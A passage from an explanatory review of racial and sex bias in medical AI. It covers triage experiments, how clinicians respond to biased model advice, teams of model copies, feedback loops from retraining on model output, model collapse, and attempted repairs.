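The models thus turned a true difference in prevalence into a near-uniform choice of diagnosis. The nine-to-one ratio describes people who have IIH, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten young women with these symptoms have it. Nor is it a reason to stop looking for a tumor in the others. IIH can also cause permanent loss of sight, so Wong argues that patients with these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the cause. The models seemed to treat the symptoms as serious, since their average severity ratings stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every patient.

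But the diagnosis doesn't explain the whole gap. Claude mentioned IIH for every 25-year-old man too. The difference was that it also listed a possible tumor or other mass for 96.7% of the men, the same share that it sent to the emergency room. It diagnosed IIH in 86.7% of 38-year-old women and still sent all of them. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 66.7% of 25-year-old women and 53.3% of the men, and named a mass or tumor for none of the women and a third of the men. Those differences are much smaller than its 60-point gap in referrals.

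A more direct test would give the model the diagnosis and ask only how urgent the case is, or ask about urgency first. Wong's answer format put the diagnosis first and the reasoning last, which may have led the models to produce a diagnosis before assessing the danger.

The sampling temperature probably also widened the gap. Wong used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often than it would at a temperature of 1. If a single word choice decided the referral, Claude's rates of 6.7% and 96.7% would become about 31% and 73% at a temperature of 1, and the gap would shrink from 90 percentage points to 42.

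These results come from one set of symptoms in one wording. Wong also offered the models only three actions (emergency room, doctor's appointment and self-care), and many answers recommending an appointment called for an urgent one. Without clinicians' answers for comparison, Wong can't tell whether the models exaggerated doctors' habits or copied them.

### Labels that lower a patient's priority

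A model may react more to how a record describes a patient's history than to the patient's race. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They then asked three open models which patient to treat first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient well above chance.

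The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This harm occurred in every model and at both hospitals. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons.

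Stigmatizing versions of a detail also did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases don't always state the same facts. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is in a different and arguably more dangerous medical situation than someone in stable treatment. Lowering that patient's priority is a worse mistake than reacting to tone, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone.

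Unlike most swap studies, this one uses the patients' outcomes as a baseline. A model that passed over the patient who deteriorated made the wrong choice, whatever the staff thought at the time. According to UT Southwestern's account, people doing triage show a similar pattern with patients they label "frequent flyers". But the study didn't test clinicians on the same pairs, so it's unclear whether the models reflected, amplified or weakened that habit.

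Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This is compatible with the race results of Wang and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. If a model treats Black patients as more urgent, adding "Black" to the record of the patient who later deteriorated would move that patient up the queue, which would not count as a harmful shift.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) compared the recommendations of OpenAI's consumer health service with triage levels that physicians had agreed on, and also found no statistically significant demographic bias. This is evidence against large biases, such as the ones Wong found, but small ones are easy to miss. A net shift of 4% would change the answer in only two cases out of 50.

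A model that ignores race could still treat Black patients worse because of labels in their records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of Black patients' records and 5% of White patients' records contain a stigmatizing label, and that the label causes the patient to lose their place in 9% of close decisions. Black patients would then lose 0.9% of close decisions because of the label, and White patients 0.45%. Changing "Black" to "White" in the record would not reveal this difference, because the label would remain. Beach and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found more doubting or negative language about Black patients in real notes, so the problem is realistic, though nobody has measured its size in triage.

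### What clinicians do with the same cases

Ideally, researchers would make the second measurement by giving clinicians the same cases with the same swap. A clinician who sees both versions will notice the swap, so researchers have to give each version to different people and compare the averages. That takes many clinicians, whereas one model can answer both versions in separate sessions, so that the first doesn't affect its answer to the second.

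An early study, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim and colleagues, 2023), compared chatbots' answers with clinicians', but with only one answer per version. Another from that period, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, added "White" or "Black" to 45 vignettes and checked GPT-4's triage levels. Reviewers marked a level as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. This scoring can hide a bias, because a model could overestimate urgency for Black patients and underestimate it for White patients, yet get the same number right for both. Wang and colleagues found something similar, with nearly equal accuracy for both groups but a consistent difference in the direction of the errors.

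In a study cited by Young and Matthews, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model to reproduce triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, then changed the patient's gender in the records. The study covered more than 150,000 emergency admissions. The model stood in for the staff, who could never have reassessed so many patients. It gave the less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was listed as female.

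If that means 2.1 percentage points, it is close to the net bias of about 1.7 points calculated above for Gemini-3-Flash. This similarity is the nearest thing to evidence of reflection in triage, but it is weak because the two hospitals are in different countries and the stand-in may have added its own bias to what it learned from the staff.

Hospital records are rougher evidence of how clinicians treat different groups, because the groups don't arrive with identical illnesses. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that men were more likely than women to be triaged as urgent or admitted. It also cites consistent research showing that clinicians give Black patients lower triage scores than White patients, investigate them less thoroughly and make them wait longer. Differences in illness could justify part of these gaps, but Young and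 Matthews cite an analysis of matched cases that also found lower scores and longer waits for Black patients.

### The problem of direction

Models therefore seem to share some of clinicians' biases and reverse others:

| Patient | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | More urgent, in Wang and colleagues' five models | Less urgent |
| Female rather than male | Less urgent for young women in Wong's test and in two of Young and Matthews's five models | Less urgent |
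| Described as a frequent visitor | Lower priority | Lower priority |

Compared with clinicians' decisions, the result for race is a reversal. Any explanation of the race result should also account for the result for sex, since the same kinds of model produced both.

Post-training may have reversed a bias that the models had learned, but this would explain only some of the results. Post-training made OLMo invent too many women in jobs where it had previously invented too few, so a similar correction could have made models especially careful with Black patients. Omar, Soffer and colleagues also found that models more often sent patients to urgent care if they belonged to groups that developers would want to protect. But several models still treated women as less urgent, though developers presumably want to protect them too. Rich patients also got more scans, which a developer trying to correct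 social bias would not want.

The models may instead be responding to real differences in risk. Black Americans have higher rates of several serious diseases, and the medical literature discusses those differences extensively. A model trained on it could learn to associate Black patients with higher risk even if the clinicians who wrote hospital notes took those patients' symptoms less seriously. The review by Omar and colleagues cites a study in which GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death for 62.25% of Black patients and 56.54% of White patients. In *Same child, different risk*, researchers asked seven newer models which of two healthy ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with everything else equal. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child in most versions of the question. The models chose the low-income child over the high-income child in 40 of 42 decisions.

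Those answers match the direction of real differences in American obesity rates. They also show how a model can turn a population statistic into a judgment about a child who is otherwise identical to the other child in the question.

This explanation also fits the results for sex, because IIH is more common in young women and the diagnosis made their cases look less urgent. It doesn't explain the income result well, since being rich doesn't make a patient more likely to need a scan. It also poorly explains the sixfold excess of mental health assessments, which is far larger than any difference in need that the researchers could justify.

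If the models respond to risk, they should add urgency mainly for complaints where Black patients really are in more danger, and not for something like a sprained ankle. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which swapped both sex and race in triage cases, provides a hint of this pattern. According to Young and Matthews's summary, the models' demographic preferences emerged in specific clinical contexts.

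A third possibility is that mentioning any race changes the answer. Medical writers often leave race out, so a model might treat a case that mentions it as unusual. Since both the Black and White versions state a race, this effect could explain a gap between them only if it were stronger for "Black". That is plausible, because the exam questions that Cerdeña and colleagues studied often used race as a clue to the answer.

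A version of the case with no race stated can help test this. Wong's results illustrate the method with sex. For the 38-year-old, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the emergency room 100% of the time when no sex was stated, 93.3% of the time for a man and 73.3% for a woman, so stating the sex lowered urgency mostly for women. Gemini's rate with no sex stated was 16.7%, halfway between its rates for the man and the woman. Wong did not test a version with no sex stated for the 25-year-old, where the gaps in Claude and GPT were largest, so it is unclear whether those two models lowered the women's urgency or raised the men's. For race, a researcher could also add an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's hometown, to see whether any extra description makes a model more cautious.

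Of the three explanations, a response to differences in risk accounts for the most results, including those for sex. It explains only their direction, because the models react more strongly than the differences in risk seem to warrant. Post-training may add to the effect for Black patients, but we can only guess how much until someone tests copies of a model from different stages of training.

### When a difference is justified

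Sex can be good evidence about illness, so treating a man and a woman differently isn't always a mistake. For example, a young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man does not. Different treatment is harder to judge when sex or race makes a diagnosis more or less likely but doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

A simple rule from decision theory helps here. A patient should go to the emergency room if

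p × H > C

where p is the probability of a dangerous condition, H is the harm that quick treatment would prevent, and C is the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sex matters to the decision only if it moves p from one side of C/H to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of men and 2% of women with certain symptoms have a brain tumor. If missing a tumor is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1% and both should go. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5% and only the men should go on the risk of a tumor alone.

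But p has to include every dangerous condition. In Wong's case, a young woman may be less likely than a man to have a tumor but more likely to have IIH, which can blind her. Replacing one dangerous diagnosis with another is no reason to lower the urgency much. Even where a difference in risk justifies a difference in care, the difference in care should be proportional to the difference in risk. If a condition mostly affects women, that can justify ranking it higher among a woman's possible diagnoses, but it hardly justifies diagnosing it in 60 women out of 60.

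Using race in a clinical decision requires stronger evidence than using sex, because race matches biology poorly. Doctors can often measure what race is supposed to predict. When a patient has a headache, a triage nurse learns more from the patient's blood pressure reading than from the average blood pressure of Black Americans. Once a record includes vital signs, medications and past illnesses, race may add very little. As the old kidney formula shows, a correction for race can also delay care, even if it looks scientific.

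Evidence for a difference also has to come from patients' health, not just from how doctors treated them. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest bias against women in Young and Matthews's test, yet its scores predicted hospital admission almost equally well for men and women, with a gap of only 0.013. This doesn't show that the model was right to treat women as less urgent, because doctors decide who is admitted and their decisions may be biased too. Jarrett and colleagues used a better check, whether the patient later deteriorated, though this still depends partly on the care the patient received.

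## Clinicians, teams of models and retraining on model output

A model that reflects a bias without amplifying it can still make patients' care less equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors send 50% of men and 40% of women with the same symptoms to the emergency room, and that a model trained on their decisions recommends it at the same rates. If doctors adopt the model's answer in a quarter of cases and otherwise decide for themselves, the gap stays at 10 percentage points. But if doctors always decide for themselves, and a recommendation to send a patient makes them 25 points more likely to do so, the rate rises by 12.5 points for men and 10 for women, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12.5.

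Something similar can happen when several copies of a model discuss a case, or when a later model trains on an earlier one's output.

### Advice that clinicians can overrule

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how people respond to deliberately biased advice. In their study, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and varied his race and religion at random.

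One group decided without advice. The others got advice from a fair or a biased version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers made the biased version with only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for a risk of violence. The table shows the clinicians' results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Calling the police on Black rather than White men | Calling the police on Muslim men rather than men of unstated religion | Calling the police when the model advised it |
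|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Fair recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Fair flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Only biased recommendations produced statistically significant gaps by race or religion. Clinical training gave no clear protection, since the other participants' odds ratios under biased recommendations were similar (1.55 and 1.72). The clinicians had shown no significant bias without advice, so the model introduced a disparity rather than amplifying an existing one. The experiment therefore can't show whether advice adds to doctors' existing bias or replaces their judgment.

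The form of the advice clearly affected how closely clinicians followed it, but its effect on the racial gap is less clear. By a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance, while the difference for Muslim men probably isn't. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model advised calling the police unreasonably often. Clinicians might not ignore flags from a model with a subtler bias.

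Fair advice seems to leave an existing gap in physicians' accuracy between patients roughly unchanged. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, consulted GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap was 16 points before the advice and 15 after.

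The relative gap in mistakes, however, widened, because mistakes fell by about a third for the White man and by nearly half for the Black woman. With one case and 25 physicians per patient, neither calculation is precise. The physicians also knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful. Most importantly, GPT-4's suggestions for this case did not change with the patient's race or gender, so the trial provides little evidence about advice that varies with either.

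Trials from 2026 confirm that advice changes physicians' decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, although physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 decisions with a model's help. The researchers did not warn them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate, but they also relied on false advice. If a model makes more mistakes about one group of patients, such reliance would lead to more mistakes in that group's care. To measure this effect, a trial would have to vary both the patient's group and the advice, as Adam and colleagues did.

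### Five copies of one model

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before settling on an answer, in the hope that mistakes will cancel out. A bias that all the copies share won't cancel out, and a majority vote can amplify it. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of rating a Black patient as urgent and a 40% chance of rating an identical White patient as urgent. If five copies vote independently, the majority rates the Black patient as urgent 68% of the time and the White patient 32% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 37. At low rates, voting shrinks the gap instead. If the chances are 5% and 2%, the majority almost never rates either patient as urgent, and the gap nearly disappears.

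Wang and colleagues tested real teams, using the five models that had each leaned towards treating Black patients as more urgent. A team was five copies of one model working on the same 120 emergency cases. The copies first answered separately. They then read some of the others' decisions, without the reasons, and revised their own in two rounds. A final step merged the five answers into one. The researchers compared four ways of sharing answers:

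- **Pool:** every copy reads the other four.
- **Ring:** every copy reads its two neighbors.
- **Chain:** every copy reads only the one before it.
- **Hub:** one copy reads the other four, and they read only that one.

The gap is the average difference in triage level, on the five-level ESI scale, between the Black and White versions of a patient. Each cell of the table shows the gap in the separate answers, then the gap in the team's decision. In every case, the Black version was assigned more urgent care on average.

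| Model | Pool | Ring | Chain | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.044 → 0.047 | 0.036 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.064 | 0.039 → 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.058 → 0.069 | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.086 → 0.053 | 0.056 → 0.025 |
| MedGemma | 0.042 → 0.053 | 0.053 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.039 | 0.064 → 0.039 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 → 0.025 | 0.014 → 0.025 | 0.031 → 0.039 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.061 → 0.039 | 0.053 → 0.044 | 0.050 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.050 |

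The gap was in the same direction in all 20 combinations. The researchers ran each combination three times. The team favored the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs and neither version in the other three.

These gaps are small. The largest among the teams' final decisions is 0.069, from 360 pairs of decisions by Mistral's pool. The pool rated the Black version as more urgent in 35 pairs and the White version as more urgent in 10, a net shift of one level for about seven patients in 100.

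Wang and colleagues count a team as amplifying the gap if its gap equals or exceeds the one in the separate answers, and 13 of the 20 combinations qualify. Under the definitions used here, 12 are amplification, one (Phi-4's pool) is reflection and seven are attenuation. Two of the 12 (Qwen3's pool and Llama's hub) depend on a change of about one pair in 360. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after the discussion.

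Chance could explain many of the individual changes. How answers are shared can't affect a copy that hasn't read any yet, so the first number should be the same across each row apart from random variation. For Mistral it ranges from 0.022 to 0.086, a difference larger than the change in any single cell. The study is good evidence that discussion doesn't remove a shared bias, but it doesn't show that any particular way of sharing answers makes the bias worse.

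In one case, discussion widened the difference between the White and Black versions of a patient. The patient was a 47-year-old man who had a fever two days after a procedure and had once had a sudden cardiac arrest. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose the more urgent level 2 and two chose level 3. Those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers, which increased the average difference between the versions from 0.6 levels to a full level. But the study counts this case as no change, because its baseline is the median of the separate answers, which was already 2 for the Black version. Using the average as the baseline instead could change the number of teams counted as amplifying bias.

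A disparity can also appear during discussion but be absent from the final decision. In another test, with patients described as male or female, Qwen3 showed no sex gap in its separate answers or its final decisions. But in the hub arrangement, the gap in recommendations for imaging scans changed in ten cases during the first round of discussion, each time towards men. The researchers call this result exploratory.

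### Showing the team several versions of a patient

Each copy in these teams receives only one version of the patient, so none of them can compare its answer with the answer for the other version. When the researchers told the final step to ignore race, or removed race from the text it read, the gap moved by no more than about 0.02 and showed no consistent improvement. The copies' triage levels already contained the difference. When the researchers told every copy to set aside stereotypes, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

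Reading the copies' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. The researchers had Qwen3 and Mistral explain every decision, and collected 1,983 explanations from pairs of runs in which the Black and White versions ended at different levels. None of the explanations mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues then gave each copy a different version of the same patient, with race given as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or not stated. The final step used the version without race. To test whether discussion brought the copies together, they measured the gap that remained between the copy given the Black version and the copy given the White one. In the pool, where every copy reads all the others in every round, the gap was 67 to 94% smaller than in the original team. In the chain, which never brings all five views together, the gap remained in two models and widened in three.

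The percentages should be read with care because they compare a gap between two final decisions, in the original figure, with a gap between two members of a team, in the new one. The new team reads all five versions whatever the patient's race and makes one decision per patient, so that decision can't depend on a race label. The 67 to 94% shows how far the copies came to agree, and copies in a pool tend to agree on almost anything.

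A simpler fix is to remove race from the case given to every copy. This also reduces the final gap to zero, and the researchers found that accuracy barely changed. They argue that their method could still help when a model can infer race from other details, such as neighborhood or language. Their experiments used only explicit labels, so they have not yet shown this advantage.

### How model output becomes training text

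Retraining on model output works more slowly than a discussion, but it could affect every later model. The process begins when a model drafts a note and a clinician signs it with much of the wording intact. The note stays in the patient's record, and staff copy parts of it into later notes. A developer then collects the hospital's records to train a new model. If nothing marks the sentences the old model wrote, the new one learns them as if they were clinicians' own observations, and then drafts notes itself.

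Papers can reach training data in a similar way. An author drafts a review with a model's help, a journal publishes it, and a developer's software collects it from the web. Synthetic patient records reach training data most directly, since developers often create them to train other models.

Models could already be training on medical records that earlier models wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, cite figures showing that 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI in clinical work by 2024. They describe how an omission could spread. A model writes "no acute findings" about an X-ray with a subtle collapsed lung, the report enters the record, and a later model learns that such X-rays are normal.

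### A 60% association over twenty models

Training on model-written text doesn't by itself strengthen an association. Suppose human writers describe 60% of patients with a disease as women. The first model trains on their text, and each later model trains on the previous model's output. The table compares three chains. In the first, every model reproduces the proportions in its training text exactly. In the second, every model exaggerates them slightly, as if it wrote at a temperature of about 0.9, which turns 60% into 61%. The third chain has the same exaggeration, but new human writing makes up half of the training text from the second model on.

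| Model | Faithful copying | Slight exaggeration | Slight exaggeration, half human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 66% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| 20 | 60% | 94% | 62% |

No model in the second chain exaggerates its training data more than the first model did, but each starts from the level of exaggeration the previous one reached. In the third chain, the human text removes half of the accumulated exaggeration each time.

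*Data Feedback Loops* turns this into a general limit. Let δ be the most that a model's output can differ in bias from its training data. If half of each new training set is human, half of the previous excess carries over, and the total excess can't be more than δ + δ/2 + δ/4 + …, which adds up to 2δ. More generally, with m new human examples and k model-made examples in each round:

Total amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

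In the third chain, a model adds at most about 2.1 points to any starting share, so the limit is 4.2 points and women's share can never pass 64.2%. If only a tenth of the new text were human, the limit would be ten times δ. With no new human text, there is no limit of this kind unless the models copy the proportions exactly.

The proof assumes that a model's error doesn't grow as its training data grow. It also assumes that models change only the labels, not the cases they label. Notes about real patients fit the second assumption fairly well, because the hospital's patients stay the same whoever writes about them, but synthetic records don't fit it, because the model generates the patients too.

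Taori and Hashimoto, who wrote the paper, also ran such loops. In one, a model labeled photographs of activities that skewed female. Women appeared in 70% of the original photographs, but the first model labeled 90% as showing women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models had labeled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when they had labeled half. The first model's error was so large that the limit exceeded 100% and therefore ruled out no outcome.

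In text, the effect of retraining on model output depended on the decoding rule. The researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on a mixture of human sentences and its own. When the model sampled words from its probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per passage, their measure of repetitive writing, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With the same search, the share of toxic passages fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. A feedback loop can therefore weaken an association if the first model already understated it.

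Even a model that faithfully copies the proportions in its training data can lose a small group, because it writes a limited number of records. If 1% of the patients should be women and the model writes 100 records, there is a 37% chance that none describes a woman. A next model trained only on those records would have no examples of women, although the average share of women over many such chains of models would still be 1%.

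### What a chain of models converges on

The table assumes that each model learns only from its own training text. In practice, developers usually start from a model already trained on a large amount of other text, and what that model learned earlier can pull the chain away from the new text. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect using iterated learning, a theory psychologists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

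In the theory, a learner begins with a prior, P₀(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any examples. One hypothesis might be that nearly all patients with sarcoidosis are Black. The learner then sees examples d and updates:

P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h)

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, produces new examples from it, and passes them to the next learner, which has the same prior. Each round applies the prior again, and the original examples lose influence. Ren and colleagues proved that after enough rounds the chain settles on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior.

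Retraining therefore amplifies the model's own prior, which may differ from the association in the text. Suppose a hospital's records describe a third of sarcoidosis patients as Black, but the starting model strongly expects a Black patient. Over repeated rounds of retraining that began with those records, the output could drift towards describing nearly all sarcoidosis patients as Black. If the starting model instead strongly expected a patient who was not Black, the same process could weaken or reverse the association.

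The result depends on each learner choosing the single most probable hypothesis. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe an older theorem by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. A chain of these learners ends up with each hypothesis as often as the prior would predict. The original records still lose their influence, but the chain doesn't exaggerate the prior, because the exaggeration comes from picking the most probable option, as it does in decoding.

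Language models are not perfect Bayesian learners, so Ren and colleagues also tested the theory. In one experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms after reading its own earlier examples. Models tend to prefer common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words rose from half of the 20 starting examples to 96%. It stayed at 50% when the researchers passed on only the uncommon ones between rounds.

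Clinicians who edit a model's drafts could do the same kind of filtering, but it would help only if they removed the bias in question. In Zhou and colleagues' study of drafted notes, clinicians added more of the listed stigmatizing terms than they removed.

### Model collapse and patient groups

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety when models train on earlier models' output. Rare content usually disappears first. A study by He and colleagues is the most direct medical test of this. They trained models on real clinical text, had them write new text, and trained the next generation only on that new text. Each generation started from the same original model, so any decline came from the text and not from repeatedly training one model.

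By the fourth generation, the number of different words in radiology reports had fallen from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports the researchers sampled. In a smaller set of clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222. These experiments used no real text after the first round, which makes them a worst case. They show that repeated retraining on model output can erase rare diseases from the text. The researchers did not report how the patients' race or sex changed in the text.

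They did measure sex in a parallel experiment with synthetic chest X-rays. Men's share rose from 53% in the real images to 70% in the fourth generation, so the synthetic images amplified the imbalance in the real ones. This is the nearest thing to a medical demonstration of the 60% example, but the images also became much less realistic. If the researchers or a program judged sex from the image, part of the shift could come from misreading poor images. Adding real images to each round reduced the shift towards men, but producing more synthetic images did not.

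Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that bias can grow before the writing gets noticeably worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies and then on its own biographies for five rounds. They measured the gap in how well it recognized men's and women's occupations. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while a general knowledge score barely changed. By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 32.

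The increase was not steady in every version. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth, as the model became worse at recognizing occupations overall. Training on the human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, before the model was trained on any of its own output. The gap measures unequal accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether the model linked jobs to men or women more strongly than its training text did.

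Methods that reduce model collapse may not stop bias from growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2 leaned further to the political right as it was retrained on its own output, even when such methods were used. Different groups of the model's internal units seemed to be responsible for collapse and for the growing bias.

Clinicians would probably notice severe collapse. In He and colleagues' test, two physicians edited discharge summaries until they were acceptable, and rewrote 57% of the content from the first generation but about 88% from the third and fourth. A change in the mix of patients is harder to notice, because a summary about a man can be good in itself. Someone would have to count patients across thousands of records to find that there were fewer women.

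## What attempted repairs show about the cause

Trying to repair a bias can help show where it comes from. If a model only reflects an association in its training text, changing the text should change the output by about the same amount. If training or decoding exaggerates the association, changing that step should reduce the bias even with the same text. Moving one threshold had this effect in Zhao and colleagues' image model, with its training data unchanged.

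A successful repair doesn't prove where the bias began, because a change at one stage can cancel out a bias from another. Suppose women are 60% of the patients with some disease in the training text, and a temperature of 0.5 raises their share of the output to 69%. If a developer rebalances the text to 50%, the output also falls to 50%, because a low temperature doesn't change an even split. Rebalancing the text removes the whole 19-point excess, even though nearly half of it came from decoding. Similarly, a developer could tell the model to describe as many men as women, which could hide a bias that the model had copied faithfully from its text.

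### Adding balanced cases

Pretraining a model again on rebalanced text is expensive. In the closest medical experiment, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024) instead gave further training to an existing model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini. They started with difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA, each with a question and four possible answers. They left out cases about pregnancy and women's health, then wrote versions of the rest that varied the patient's gender and ethnicity. They trained the model on 1,409 examples balanced across these groups. The table shows its accuracy for each group, in percentage points above or below its accuracy when the case stated no gender or no ethnicity.

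| Patient | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the range across ethnic groups grew from about 6 points to 8. The model had been most accurate for Black patients and became least accurate for them, even though the added cases were balanced by ethnicity.

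Some of these changes may be due to chance. The differences are all close to multiples of half a point, which would fit about 200 test cases per group. If so, the 5-point drop for Black patients is about ten cases. The figures also can't show whether the model became more accurate overall, because they are all relative to its accuracy on the neutral versions.

The experiment favors neither reflection nor amplification. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training text, and 1,409 cases are very few compared with the text used in pretraining, so that text could still have caused the uneven result. The experiment does show that balancing the number of cases doesn't guarantee balanced results, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues also found with photographs.

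### Training on matched questions

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer whoever the patient is. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, began with about 1,500 medical questions that didn't mention race or gender. Google's Gemini answered each question, then added a randomly chosen race or gender to it. The model being trained answered the new version twice. The researchers labeled the answer closer in meaning to Gemini's as the preferred one and used these pairs for preference training.

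The repair was applied to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two medical models, Meditron and OpenBioLLM. Before the repair, changing the patient's description moved OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan by more than 15 percentage points in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in one. Afterwards, the gaps in pain treatment, scans and referrals were smaller in every model. Significant differences in Meditron's pain decisions and in the models' triage ratings disappeared.

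Accuracy did not drop much on 500 questions from PubMedQA, but that test measures how well a model identifies what published research supports, not whether it makes good decisions about patients. A model could pass the fairness test by refusing pain medication to everyone equally, even though every patient in the pain cases should have received it.

The repair worked almost as well when the researchers used each model as its own teacher in place of Gemini. To answer more evenly, the models mainly had to stop reacting to the patient's race and gender, and they could evidently do this without better medical text or a stronger model to copy.

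The bias shrank although the pretraining text stayed the same, a result that fits both amplification and reflection. Even if a model had faithfully copied a link between race and treatment from its text, that link wouldn't affect its answer to the neutral question, which doesn't mention race. Its neutral answer would therefore be an equally good reference.

### Instructions at the time of use

The simplest repair is to add a sentence to the request. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) had Gemma 2 generate 500 fictional patients who abused cocaine, and 88% were Black. When they told it to avoid demographics that only reflected stereotypes, the share fell to 64%.

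The model and its training text were the same with and without the instruction about stereotypes, so the text alone doesn't determine the output. But the instruction also changes which part of the training text the output should be compared with. A request that mentions stereotypes resembles passages about fairness more than an ordinary case report, and those passages may describe different patients. Testing the model with instructions therefore can't distinguish reflection from amplification either.

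Attempted repairs can also have side effects. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models 500 medical questions each, with and without a sentence asking them to consider equity. Adding the sentence raised the share of answers that brought up a demographic detail the question hadn't stated from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the share rose in every model. A sentence of similar length about avoiding diagnostic errors had far less effect.

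Most of the additions were general statements about populations, and most were correct. But in one case, about a woman with a painless neck swelling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after weighing disease rates in Black and Hispanic women, although the question hadn't given her race. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Mardian and Liu suspect that the models learned the connection from writing about equity, which often mentions such groups. If so, the side effect would be a kind of reflection, but they didn't check any training text.

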